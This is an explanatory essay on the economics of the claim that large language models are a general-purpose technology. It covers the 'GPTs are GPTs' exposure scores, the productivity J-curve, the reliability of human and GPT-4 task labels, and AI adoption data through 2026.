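# Eloundou and colleagues' argument that large language models are a general-purpose technology

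## General-purpose technologies and Daniel Rock's research before 2023

In March 2023, Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock argued in "GPTs are GPTs" that generative pre-trained transformers are a general-purpose technology. These transformers are the best-known kind of large language model, a model trained on large amounts of text that can produce and transform text and code. The title plays on two meanings of "GPT", the name of the model family and economists' long-standing abbreviation for general-purpose technologies such as steam power and electricity.

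The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed in 1995 that a few general-purpose technologies drive whole eras of growth. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019) gives the three criteria for such a technology that economists usually draw from the 1995 work: it is used widely across many sectors, it improves rapidly, and it leads to further innovation in the sectors that use it. A technology can meet one criterion and fail the others. Screws, for example, are used in almost every industry, but they have changed little in a century and few firms reorganise their work around them.

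Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar gave a fuller definition in their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*. They define a general-purpose technology as a single technology, recognisable as the same one throughout its life, that starts with much room for improvement and eventually has wide use, many different uses and many spillovers into other activities. They distinguish wide use from many uses because a technology such as the light bulb can be in nearly every building and still have one main purpose. Their definition covers a technology's whole lifetime, so applying it to a young technology is partly a forecast. Most technologies improve somewhat and inspire some further invention, so whether a technology qualifies is a matter of degree.

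### Why firms may innovate too little, too late

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg attribute growth to a loop between the sector that makes the technology and the sectors that use it. An improvement in the technology makes its users' own research and development more productive. The users respond with complementary innovation, or co-invention, which includes new software, products, work processes and forms of organisation. Those innovations make the technology more useful, which increases demand for it and raises the return on improving it again. The next improvement reaches every sector that uses the technology, including those that did not contribute to it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, argue that this loop distinguishes general-purpose technologies from other useful ones because it works against innovation's usual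 tendency towards decreasing returns.

The loop also gives separate firms a reason to invest too little. In an invented example, an improvement would cost the maker of a technology 10, and each of five industries would gain 4 from it if the industry also spent 1 on redesigning its work. The gains total 20 and the costs 15, so the maker and its users would together be better off by 5. But the maker has to recover its 10 through the prices it charges. If it can collect only 40% of its users' gains, it earns 8 and does not make the improvement.

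Suppose the maker can collect 60% of the value. If all five industries take part, it earns 12 and goes ahead. If one industry fails to redesign its work, the maker's revenue falls to 9.6 and it drops the project. The other four industries then lose an improvement that would have been worth 16 and cost 14 in total.

Economists call the problem between maker and user a vertical externality, and the dependence of one user industry on another a horizontal externality. Cockburn and colleagues explain that weak incentives in one sector can reduce innovation throughout the system, because that sector's inventions would have encouraged improvements that benefited all the others. These externalities can also push investment towards the wrong applications, and delay it while the maker waits for a market and the users wait for a better product. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described the outcome as "too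 little, too late" compared with what the firms would do if they could coordinate, so investment could still be large in absolute terms.

### The electric factory

The standard example of co-invention and delay is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1990 in "The Dynamo and the Computer". In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts, belts and pulleys. At first, owners who switched to electricity only replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor, which saved some energy but changed little else.

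The bigger gains came when engineers fitted each machine with its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter, single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But they first had to design new buildings and new ways of organising production, and many had steam plants that still worked and were not worth scrapping early. Syverson (2022) reports in *The Productivity J-Curve* that more than half of American manufacturing establishments still had no electric power in 1919, thirty years after alternating-current systems were standardised. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s.

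Statistical work on later technologies has found similar delays, and that some adopters fail. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study by David Dranove and coauthors, which found that hospitals cut their costs only several years after adopting electronic medical records, and mainly if they were large or in a city with many health-technology workers. Hospitals without such a local workforce had substantially higher costs and little benefit even after six years. Waiting was evidently not enough, because the two groups differed in their capacity for co-invention.

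### Scoring tasks for machine learning

Rock came to these questions as a doctoral student of the economist Erik Brynjolfsson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In an interview with the podcast hosts Benzell and Fradkin, Rock recalled a 2013 seminar at which a roboticist said truly self-driving cars were decades away, while other well-informed people expected them in five to ten years. Rock concluded that a subject experts disagreed about so widely was worth studying.

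Researchers can make progress without predicting the date of a breakthrough by asking which parts of existing jobs a technology could do. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, did this for machine learning, a family of methods by which programs improve at a task through experience. They used O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which breaks each job into tasks, and scored 18,156 of those tasks for "suitability for machine learning".

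The scores come from a rubric that Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published in 2017. It reflects what the machine learning of the time needed to work, such as clearly defined inputs and outputs, plenty of digital examples to learn from, and some tolerance for error. According to the Hoover Institution's *How will machine learning transform labor market*, the rubric has 23 questions, each answered on a scale from 1 (very low suitability) to 5 (very high). Raters applied it to 2,059 "detailed work activities", which are more general than tasks and recur in different jobs. The researchers then combined those scores into figures for tasks and 950 occupations.

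Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that machine learning affects different occupations from earlier waves of automation. They found that most occupations include at least some tasks suitable for machine learning, but few consist entirely of tasks it could take over. They also concluded that employers usually need to redesign jobs to realise the technology's potential.

The article described machine learning as a general-purpose technology, and two of these findings fit that description. Suitable tasks appear in most occupations, which suggests that use could become pervasive, and the need to redesign jobs is a form of co-invention. Both findings concern potential, however. A high score means that a task, as O*NET describes it, looks like something machine learning can do. It doesn't show whether any firm has tried this or would profit from trying. The scores also apply to only one generation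 of technology. Rock told Benzell and Fradkin that these scores differ a great deal from those for large language models in the 2023 paper, which also rates O*NET tasks but only on whether a language model could help to halve the time each task takes with no loss of quality.

### The productivity J-curve

If a technology brings benefits only after years of co-invention, those years should look disappointing. Rock, Brynjolfsson and Chad Syverson add that the way statisticians measure productivity will make them look worse than they are.

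When a firm spends a year retraining staff and rewriting its procedures around a new computer system, it pays wages for work that yields nothing to sell but creates a lasting asset. Economists call such assets intangible capital, and national accounts largely miss them. During that year, the accounts record the work but not the asset it creates, so productivity looks too low. In later years, the asset helps produce goods and services that the accounts do record, but it is still missing from the recorded inputs, so productivity looks too high. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) named this pattern after its shape on a graph, a dip followed by a rise.

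The algebra is a small extension of standard growth accounting. Total factor productivity is output that measured labour and capital cannot account for. Its growth is therefore the growth of output, minus the growth of labour and of capital, each weighted by its share of income. To correct this for intangibles takes two changes. The value of new intangible investment, I, goes into output, and the existing stock of intangible capital, U, goes into inputs. Write η for intangible investment's share of total output, as Syverson does, and s for the share of total income that the intangible stock earns. Then:

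true productivity growth = (1 − η) × measured productivity growth + η × growth of I − s × growth of U

When η is small, the first term is close to measured growth, and what remains is the error:

understatement ≈ (η × growth of I) − (s × growth of U)

The error changes sign in the following example, which uses invented numbers. Suppose both shares are 5%. Early on, firms are rushing to reorganise, so intangible investment grows by 20% a year while the stock grows by 8%. The statistics then understate growth by 5% of 20 minus 5% of 8, or 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 percentage points a year. Later, when the reorganisation is mostly complete, investment grows by only 2% a year while the stock, enlarged by earlier spending, grows by 10%. The result is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so the statistics now overstate growth by 0.4 points a year. If measured growth is 1% a year in both periods, the full formula puts true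 growth at 1.55% in the early period and 0.55% in the later one. The approximation gives figures 0.05 points higher because it ignores the small reduction in the first term.

The error in measured productivity depends mainly on whether intangible investment and the stock of intangible assets are growing at different rates, and much less on how large that stock is. In Syverson's account, for example, investors value a dollar of research and development at about two dollars, which suggests a dollar of hidden intangibles for every dollar spent. But the correction to productivity is tiny because firms have invested in research at a stable rate for decades.

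### How large is the hidden investment?

The national accounts don't show intangible investment directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from the stock market. They reasoned that if investors value a company at more than its measured assets cost, the company probably owns something the accounts leave out. A regression of market value on different types of capital estimates how much investors value a dollar of each type, and a value above one dollar suggests that intangibles accompany that capital. Investors value a dollar of ordinary tangible assets at about a dollar, as expected.

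The three economists lacked suitable data on individual firms for computers, so they took a figure from the literature. A 2002 study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang had found that each dollar of computer hardware and software was associated with about $12 of market value, with a standard error of $4. The economists used $10 in their J-curve calculations and repeated them with $5, $3 and $2. They also assumed that the intangible stock grows at the same rate as the computer capital it accompanies.

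With these assumptions, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that total factor productivity in the United States was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official measures showed, once they adjust for intangibles related to hardware and software. This gap accumulated over several decades. Most of it comes from software. In Syverson's breakdown for 2016, the adjustment is 12.4% for software and 3.7% for hardware. Hardware had by then entered the later part of the curve, where official statistics overstate growth, while software's position was less clear.

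Hidden investment does not explain the slowdown in measured productivity growth after about 2004. Firms were also building intangible capital before the slowdown, and correcting for it makes the slowdown larger. Syverson points out that mismeasurement can account for a slowdown only if the error changed at the right time and in the right direction.

The use of stock prices is the most debatable step. While interviewing Rock, Andrey Fradkin objected that a company's market value rises because investors expect it to have market power, which is different from having invested. Seth Benzell, the other host, gave the example of a market with room for only one social network, where the first company to arrive becomes very valuable, perhaps without having built any unusual asset. Fradkin also doubted that regressions of this kind can separate cause from effect.

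Rock replied with a remark he attributed to Bresnahan, that the capacity to earn such profits is itself an asset, so the disagreement is about interpretation. He agreed that the regressions do not show what an extra dollar of computer investment would cause, and said that they only estimate the market value of what firms have. He argued that the estimates are informative because for some twenty years they have stayed between about $4 and $12 of market value per dollar of computer investment, which rules out both a negligible stock of intangible assets and an enormous one.

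The reply is convincing about the value of firms but less so about productivity. Intangible investment belongs in output because people spent time producing it. A company that profits from being first may have produced nothing extra, and if the $10 includes such profits, the calculation adds output that never existed. The range Rock cites is also wide for this purpose, since each dollar of computers implies $9 of hidden assets at $10 of market value but only $3 at $4. The 15.9% is therefore best read as conditional on the $10 figure, though the logic of the J-curve doesn't depend on that figure.

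Some evidence that does not rely on share prices also supports the pattern. In *Unveiling the J-curve*, Bijnens, Konings and Putseys used records of transactions between Belgian businesses to measure what firms spent on software, research, design, training and organisational capital, and found a J-curve in individual firms. Their finding makes it harder to dismiss the J-curve as a by-product of stock-market valuations, though it cannot confirm the size of the American estimate.

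### Machine learning as a candidate before 2023

The J-curve describes what to expect if a technology is general-purpose, but it was still unsettled whether machine learning was one. Cockburn and colleagues had made a case for deep learning, the branch that uses many-layered neural networks. They studied papers and patents in artificial intelligence from 1990 to 2015 and found that publications on learning methods shifted markedly towards applications, particularly after 2009. They also thought deep learning might be an "invention of a method of invention", the economist Zvi Griliches's phrase for hybrid corn, because researchers in many fields could use it to make further discoveries. They called their evidence preliminary, and papers and patents are a better record of research than of use by ordinary firms.

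Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) tried to measure use more directly in *Could machine learning be a general purpose technology?*, published in *Research Policy* in 2023. Economists usually recognise general-purpose technologies with many years of hindsight, which Goldfarb and colleagues, in an earlier draft, called too late for managers who have to choose a technology strategy. They therefore turned to online job postings. A posting that asks for skills in a technology shows that the employer wants to use it, and also shows the industry and the kind of work, so researchers can track demand as it spreads beyond the firms that make the technology.

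They checked the method against existing tests based on patents and then applied it to a set of emerging technologies. They found that a cluster of machine learning and related data science technologies was "relatively likely" to be general-purpose. This result ranks the whole cluster against other candidates of the time and does not show how much machine learning alone contributed. Job postings also do not show whether employers went on to make the complementary innovations they were hiring for. Agrawal and colleagues, including Avi Goldfarb, who had helped devise the test, assumed in their own analysis that artificial intelligence was a general-purpose technology, but added in a footnote that the question was still open.

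## The 2023 paper and how it supports its claim

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues claimed that large language models (LLMs) meet the criteria for a general-purpose technology by themselves, a narrower claim than Goldfarb and colleagues made. Tyna Eloundou, Pamela Mishkin and Sam Manning worked at OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Manning also worked at the research organisation OpenResearch. The fourth author, Daniel Rock, was at the University of Pennsylvania.

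Eloundou and three colleagues posted the paper in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. They revised it that August and published a version in *Science* in June 2024. In the March 2023 introduction, they wrote that the characteristics of large language models "imply" that the models are general-purpose technologies. In the abstracts of that version and the *Science* version, they claimed only that the models have characteristics of such technologies, which is easier to defend.

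### Scoring the tasks

The authors used O*NET, the occupational database that Rock had worked with in 2018. Their edition lists 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations, and 2,087 of the broader detailed work activities. Raters judged whether access to an LLM could at least halve the time a person needs for each item, with no loss of quality. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. There are three main labels:

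- **E0, no exposure.** An LLM cannot halve the time. Repairing faulty products gets this label because most of the work needs hands, and so does any task that requires a high degree of human interaction.
- **E1, direct exposure.** An LLM can halve the time by itself, through an interface such as ChatGPT. Examples are translating a text and summarising a document of medium length.
- **E2, exposure with added software.** An LLM alone is not enough, but further software built on it could halve the time. Such software might search a company's own records or suggest live replies to customer-service staff.

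A fourth label, E3, covered tasks that need image capabilities, and the authors merged it with E2 in every analysis.

The rubric describes a model that reads and writes only text, handles about 2,000 words of context, and lacks facts from the past year unless the user supplies them. Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it because raters could apply it easily and because they expected actual time savings to fall short of the estimates.

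People and GPT-4 applied the rubric separately. The authors labelled the activities that clearly needed physical effort or dexterity. Contractors who had reviewed the output of GPT models for OpenAI labelled the other activities and some of the tasks. The authors converted the activity labels into task labels. An early version of GPT-4 labelled every task directly.

Three scores summarise each occupation. Alpha is the share of its tasks labelled E1, beta is alpha plus half the share labelled E2, and zeta is alpha plus the full share labelled E2. The half weight in beta allows for the extra investment that added software requires. An invented job with ten tasks, two labelled E1, four E2 and four E0, would have an alpha of 2/10 = 0.2, a beta of (2 + 0.5 × 4)/10 = 0.4 and a zeta of (2 + 4)/10 = 0.6. In some analyses, Eloundou and colleagues give double weight to tasks that O*NET calls "core".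 If the two E1 tasks were the invented job's only core tasks, its alpha would rise to 4/12, or 0.33.

### Pervasiveness

Eloundou and colleagues focused on pervasiveness because they thought it was easier to assess at such an early stage than some of the other criteria. Using beta, they estimated that 80% of American workers are in occupations where at least 10% of tasks are exposed, and 19% in occupations where at least half are.

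Exposure tends to rise with pay and with the preparation a job needs, although many low-wage occupations also score highly. O*NET sorts jobs into five levels of preparation. At the lowest level, no workers are in occupations with a beta above 50%. The share is 34.5% at the fourth level, which usually requires a bachelor's degree, and 26% at the fifth. Nearly every industry has some exposure, which is high in data processing and hospitals and lower in manufacturing, agriculture and mining. Only 34 occupations had no exposed tasks on any measure, including dishwashers, stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics.

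Beta is a weighted score, so "at least half of their tasks" is not a literal count. An occupation in which every task is E2 has a beta of 0.5, even if an LLM alone cannot halve the time for any of them. Under the human labels, about 3% of workers are in occupations with over half their tasks exposed when only E1 counts. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) use GPT-4's labels from 2023 and find 5.5 million American workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5 if E2 tasks get no weight, 36.2 million if they get half weight, and 74.1 million if they get full weight.

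Direct exposure is still fairly broad across jobs, but it covers few of the tasks in each. Mean alpha, based on the human labels, is 0.03 in the jobs that need the least preparation and 0.23 in those at the top two levels of preparation. The paper sets no threshold at which such figures would make a technology pervasive, and it scores no other technology for comparison. Scoring web search or spreadsheets in a similar way would probably also show some exposed tasks in most occupations, since most jobs involve some information and paperwork.

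Much of the pattern may come from this division between physical work and everything else. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) compares beta with a newer exposure measure based on reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by rewarding success. The two measures correlate at about 0.91 to 0.92 across all tasks, but at only 0.38 to 0.43 without physical tasks. The newer measure concerns a somewhat different property, so the lower correlation does not measure beta's error. It suggests, however, that researchers can agree on which work software cannot do while agreeing on little about the rest.

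Pervasiveness normally means actual use, but exposure measures only technical potential. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study adoption systematically. They cite commercial surveys and the jump in use after OpenAI put its model behind the simple ChatGPT interface, and they list obstacles to adoption such as cost, regulation and trust. For instance, a lawyer who has to check every answer against the original documents may save little time. The paper therefore shows that LLMs could become pervasive, which was probably as much as anyone could show in early 2023.

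### Complementary innovation

The paper's evidence for complementary innovation is the gap between alpha and zeta, which measures how much exposure depends on added software. The figures below use several units that are easy to confuse.

| What the figure counts | LLM alone | With added software |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks exposed, human labels | 15% | 47% |
| Share of all tasks exposed, GPT-4 labels | 14% | 56% |
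| Occupations with half their tasks exposed, human labels | 2.3% | 47.3% |
| Workers in occupations with about half or more of their tasks exposed, human labels | 3% | up to 49% |
| Jobs with over half their tasks exposed, *Science* version | 1.8% | just over 46% |

The gap in the first two rows is 0.32 by the human labels and 0.42 by GPT-4's. Mean alpha is only about 0.14, so added software would expose more than twice as many further tasks as an LLM exposes alone. The other rows change far more because they count occupations, workers or jobs that pass a cut-off, and many occupations are below 0.5 on alpha and above it on zeta. Rock has also said in interviews and talks that about 46% of *tasks* are exposed once software is included. This is a different quantity from the 46% of *jobs* in the abstract of *GPTs are GPTs* in *Science*.

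In *Labor Market Impact Potential of Large Language Models*, a talk to technology managers, Rock (2023) explained that the share of E1 tasks is a quick check for pervasiveness, and that comparing it with E2 shows whether the technology needs complements. But the headline figures for pervasiveness use beta, which includes half of E2. The E2 labels thus support two of the three criteria, and if raters were too generous with them, the evidence for both would look stronger than it is.

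The test for the E2 label is also generous. Under the rubric, raters use the label when it is "easy to imagine" software that would halve the time a task takes, even if nobody has built that software or shown that a firm would profit from it. Knowledge at Wharton quotes Rock as saying that general-purpose technologies "necessitate and spawn" complementary innovations. The gap is evidence that language models necessitate such innovations, since it shows how much room there is for them, but it doesn't show that users are innovating. The externalities that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described are a reason users might not, even where the gains would be large.

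The measure is too narrow in another respect, because E2 covers only software and leaves out the reorganisation of work. Rock answered that software complements are the minimum, and that earlier research shows organisations need to change before they benefit from new software. This is a reasonable inference, but it comes from the history of other technologies, not from the labels.

The tasks that count as E2 have also changed since 2023. Mouchel and colleagues asked seven newer models to rate O*NET tasks using an updated rubric and evidence about current AI. The models put 12% to 24% of tasks in the categories that depend on added software or image capabilities, compared with 41.4% in GPT-4's original labels. Six of the seven assigned E1 more often than GPT-4 had.

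Part of the change comes from the new rubric, which was written for a system with web browsing built in. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues had counted web retrieval as added software. When a model's maker builds in such a feature, the technology itself has improved, and that is a separate criterion from innovation by its users. The E2 label does not separate the two, so some of the gap between alpha and zeta may have been a forecast of better LLMs.

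### Research and development

For the *Science* version, the authors added an analysis of research and development tasks, which bears more directly on innovation. Rock credits a reviewer with the idea. In the talk, he showed a network of occupations linked by shared work activities. Scientists, other research staff, technology workers and teachers had the highest direct exposure.

If LLMs speed up research in many fields, each improvement in the models could lead to further inventions elsewhere, as in the loop that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described. Rock called the prospect "super exciting" and expected science and development to change most.

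The result seems to conflict with a 2023 finding by Eloundou and colleagues that occupations in which science and critical thinking are important have lower exposure. That finding came from a regression that held other skills constant, including writing and programming, which are both associated with higher exposure. Scientists write and program a great deal, so they can score highly overall even if the scientific part of their work does not. For the same reason, high exposure among researchers is weaker evidence of faster discovery than it first appears. Halving the time it takes to write a paper or some code does little to speed up a project when researchers are waiting for experimental results.

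### Improvement over time

Eloundou and colleagues treat continued improvement as established by earlier research on AI. They cite larger models, more training data and better training methods. They illustrate the pace of improvement with the rise in exam scores from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Rock said in the talk that he would "punt on" this criterion, and later told Benzell and Fradkin that the authors had done so because it was obvious.

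LLMs had clearly improved quickly by 2023, but a few years of progress could not show how long the improvement would last. The exposure scores don't show this either, because they describe roughly one generation of models. Eloundou and colleagues argued that the economic effect of LLMs would keep growing even if their capabilities stopped improving, since users would still be building complementary technologies. That may be right, but it concerns the second criterion rather than whether LLMs would keep improving.

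### How reliable are the labels?

The human raters knew LLMs well but did not come from the occupations they were judging, and they mostly did not know which occupations an activity belonged to. Gambling cage workers and online merchants, for example, share the activity "execute sales or other financial transactions", though one group handles cash in person and the other works by computer. The authors list both problems as limitations, and they collected extra labels where disagreement was large. Rock said in the talk that they had considered using experts, but that having doctors rate just the medical tasks would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The direction of the resulting errors is unclear, because an outsider may miss the tacit parts of a job and rate it too high, or miss a good use for an LLM and rate it too low.

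It is also uncertain which model the raters had in mind. The rubric refers to OpenAI's most powerful LLM, but Rock told Benzell and Fradkin that the ratings were based on expectations for the near future. GPT-4 gave mathematicians an alpha of 100%, and some mathematicians sent Mishkin angry emails. Rock replied in the talk that a plug-in linking ChatGPT to the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha had appeared only days after the paper. Under the paper's rubric, however, a plug-in counts as added software, so this example supports a high zeta, not a high alpha.

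Human and GPT-4 labels agree on whether a task is E1 80.8% of the time, but the correlation between them is only 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Agreement can be high despite the weak correlation because E1 is rare. If people give the label to 15% of tasks and GPT-4 gives it to 14%, unrelated labels would still agree about 75% of the time (0.15 × 0.14 + 0.85 × 0.86), mostly on tasks that neither labels E1.

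The published figures are enough to reconstruct roughly what happened in every 1,000 tasks:

| | GPT-4: E1 | GPT-4: not E1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: E1 | 49 | 101 | 150 |
| Human: not E1 | 91 | 759 | 850 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The two sets of labels match on 49 + 759 = 808 tasks, which gives the 81%. But of the 150 tasks that people labelled E1, GPT-4 gave the same label to only 49, compared with the 21 expected by chance. People and GPT-4 found direct exposure in about the same number of tasks, but largely in different ones.

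They agree much better on whether a task has any exposure at all. For zeta, raw agreement is again about 82%, but chance would produce only 50%, and the correlation is 0.65. The division between exposed and unexposed tasks is therefore fairly stable, but the division between E1 and E2 is not. This makes it hard to tell which jobs LLMs can help with immediately, but it matters less for the paper's main claim, which needs only the overall totals.

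Even the totals do not independently confirm each other, because Eloundou and colleagues adjusted GPT-4's prompt to bring its answers closer to the human labels. They warn that the results are sensitive to the prompt's wording. A second, slightly different prompt lowered GPT-4's average occupational beta from 0.33 to 0.26.

Changing the model that applies the rubric can matter more. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which Yin and coauthors gave the original rubric to three newer models and found that mean exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The models disagreed most about supervisory jobs and those that mix mental and physical work. The spread is not always so wide. Under a different rubric, the three models in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* gave similar averages of 29 to 33 out of 100. But the disagreement in the replication makes a single model's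 average under the 2023 rubric weak evidence about the economy.

The method treats a job as a list of separate tasks, which is a deeper limitation that better raters would not fix. Some tasks depend on others, and competent work may need skills that no list includes. Eloundou and colleagues accept that if the list is a poor description of how people work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". Rock has suggested that researchers should look either at tasks or at whole systems of production, because a new system may need different tasks. The paper looks at tasks, although most of the gains from electrifying factories came from changing the whole system of production.

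### What exposure scores can show

In the interview with Benzell and Fradkin, Rock said that the exposure scores are not designed to predict wages or employment, and that exposure measures risk in the financial sense, where the outcome can be good or bad. An LLM might do part of a radiologist's work, for instance, but would be a poor choice for telling a patient about a serious diagnosis. The *Science* article also questions whether anyone can predict if LLMs will assist workers or replace them.

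Readers have often missed the distinction. Tech Brew (2024) reported that AI could perform more than half the tasks in 1.8% of jobs, but the figure is the share of jobs in which a person could do more than half the tasks in half the time with an LLM's help. Like Rock, OpenAI has since said, in *The AI jobs transition framework*, that exposure is a guide to technical capability and cannot, on its own, show which jobs firms will automate or redesign.

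Rock's favourite use for the scores is to test whether LLMs are a general-purpose technology. If they are, Rock argues, economists should be less confident in any forecast of their long-run effects, just as James Watt could not have predicted the steam engine's effect on the world economy when it was still pumping water out of mines. The labels can be less accurate for this test than for a forecast, because errors about particular occupations matter little if they cancel out across the economy. The errors would matter if the raters, who had all worked with OpenAI's models, tended to err in the same direction.

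## Tests of the claim since 2024

In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues could show only that LLMs had the potential to spread through the economy. Surveys, payment records and conversation logs now show how far AI has spread, although most of these sources cover all AI, not just LLMs.

### How many firms and workers use AI

Since September 2023, the US Census Bureau has asked a representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in the first survey to about 10% in late 2025. The question then covered only AI used in "producing goods or services". In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI used in any business function, and the share jumped to about 17%, mostly because of the new question.

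The later rise is real growth. The share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 in the surveys with the broader question, which Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) describes how an executive order then led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question. The share was 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November, so the new term seems to have made little difference.

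Other measures of AI adoption are much higher. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compare several of them, and the polling firm Gallup has another series on workers.

| Measure | Date | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey | To 1 November 2026 | US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 25% |
| Ramp, a payments company | September 2026 | Ramp's US business customers that paid for AI that month | 55.9% |
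| McKinsey, a consultancy | May–June 2026 | Respondents in 97 countries whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | US workforce employed at firms that use AI | 78% (LLMs: 54%) |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | US workforce using generative AI at work | 41% |
| Gallup | Second quarter of 2026 | US workers who use AI in their job | 52% (daily: 15%) |

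Estimates of AI use differ partly because of firm size. Firms with at least 250 employees are only 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. In Willison's averages of the Census data to October 2026, 40.7% of these large firms use AI, compared with 23.3% of firms with one to four employees. Measures that count workers therefore tend to be higher than those that count firms.

At the end of 2025, the Census figure for AI use was 18%, compared with 78% in the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which questions executives. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that weighting by employment raises the Census figure to 32%, which closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap. Allen suggests that Census respondents may report only substantial use, and that executives may know more about what their firms do or feel pressure to report AI use.

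The commercial samples are less representative. According to Benaich, 36% of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Ramp's data cover only its own customers, so FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) overstates the result by describing it as more than half of all businesses. Ramp's figure also leaves out free tools and AI built into other software, which would make it too low.

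AI has reached most of the economy, but most people use it lightly. In May 2026, about 14% of retail businesses and 39.7% of those in the information sector used it, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Kemp reported in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* that half of American workers used AI in their jobs in February 2026, including those who used it only a few times a year, and that 13% used it daily. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found in *Firm Data on AI* that executives who use AI average just 1.5 hours a week. Most surveys like these would count a firm that uses AI only for minor tasks as an adopter, just as they would have counted a factory that had electric light in its offices but steam engines on the shop floor.

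### Whether use follows the exposure scores

The AI company Anthropic publishes an Economic Index that matches conversations with its Claude models to O*NET tasks, the same units that Eloundou and colleagues scored. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues compare each occupational group's share of this use with its share of employment. Relative to employment, use is highest in computer and mathematical jobs and nearly as high in science. Arts and media, engineering and teaching jobs also have a larger share of use than of employment. This is roughly the order that the exposure scores predicted, but the overrepresented groups employ only about 12% of workers.

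Mouchel and colleagues compared the 2023 scores with Anthropic's measure of "observed exposure" across 756 occupations. The correlation was 0.64, so the scores account for about 41% of the variation in that measure. This is a good result for scores that date from the first months of ChatGPT, but it probably overstates how well they predict adoption. Anthropic's measure combines records of use with theoretical estimates of what LLMs can do, and *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) warns that a hybrid score of this kind is not independent evidence of adoption. Some of the correlation may also come from the easy distinction between physical work and desk work.

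Industry figures avoid the first problem, but they match the predictions less closely. Information and finance lead in both the Census and Ramp data, as expected. Eloundou and colleagues also found high exposure in hospitals and lower exposure in manufacturing. In the Census data, however, the rate for health care and social assistance was only slightly above the national rate in early October 2026, at 27.6% against 24.6%. In the Ramp data, it trails manufacturing and retail. But the sector is mixed. It includes child care, and its nursing homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices.

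The four original authors and Benjamin Labaschin have also extended the scores from occupations to companies. Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues (2025), in *Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms*, took the number of staff in each occupation at 7,894 listed American firms and multiplied it by that occupation's exposure. In the average firm, 17% of tasks are exposed to an LLM alone. The figure rises to 47% if E2 tasks get half weight and 77% if they get full weight. (The 47% of all tasks in the 2023 paper gave E2 full weight, so the two figures are not comparable.)

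Labaschin and colleagues found larger differences between these three measures than between firms on any one of them. If the labels are right, a firm's potential gain depends more on whether it integrates LLMs into its software than on its workers' occupations. The extension uses the 2023 scores, so any errors in those scores carry over, and its results cannot show whether the scores are accurate.

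Errors in the exposure scores could be large. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), cited by Baily and colleagues, replicated the scoring with newer models and warned that such measures are highly sensitive to their assumptions. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that researchers should treat an LLM's unaided judgements as valid measurements only if those judgements are tied to outside evidence, open to inspection and periodically revalidated.

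The adoption data largely resolve this doubt for pervasiveness, because they show without any exposure score that half of American workers use AI. But the 77% figure for a fully integrated firm is still a forecast, so the warning fully applies to it.

### Improvement in capability and cost

In 2023, Rock thought the continued improvement of large language models was too obvious to need proof, and later evidence has supported him. Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, in January 2025, when the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, though with the help of tools.

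Baily and colleagues point out that productivity rises only when people can get more from the same inputs, so higher scores do not necessarily mean economic improvement. Between 2018 and 2020, OpenAI's GPT models grew from 117 million to as many as 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Much of the improvement in that period came from more computing power and data. Developers have since put more effort into efficiency, and Baily and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of training a comparable model halved about every eight months through 2024.

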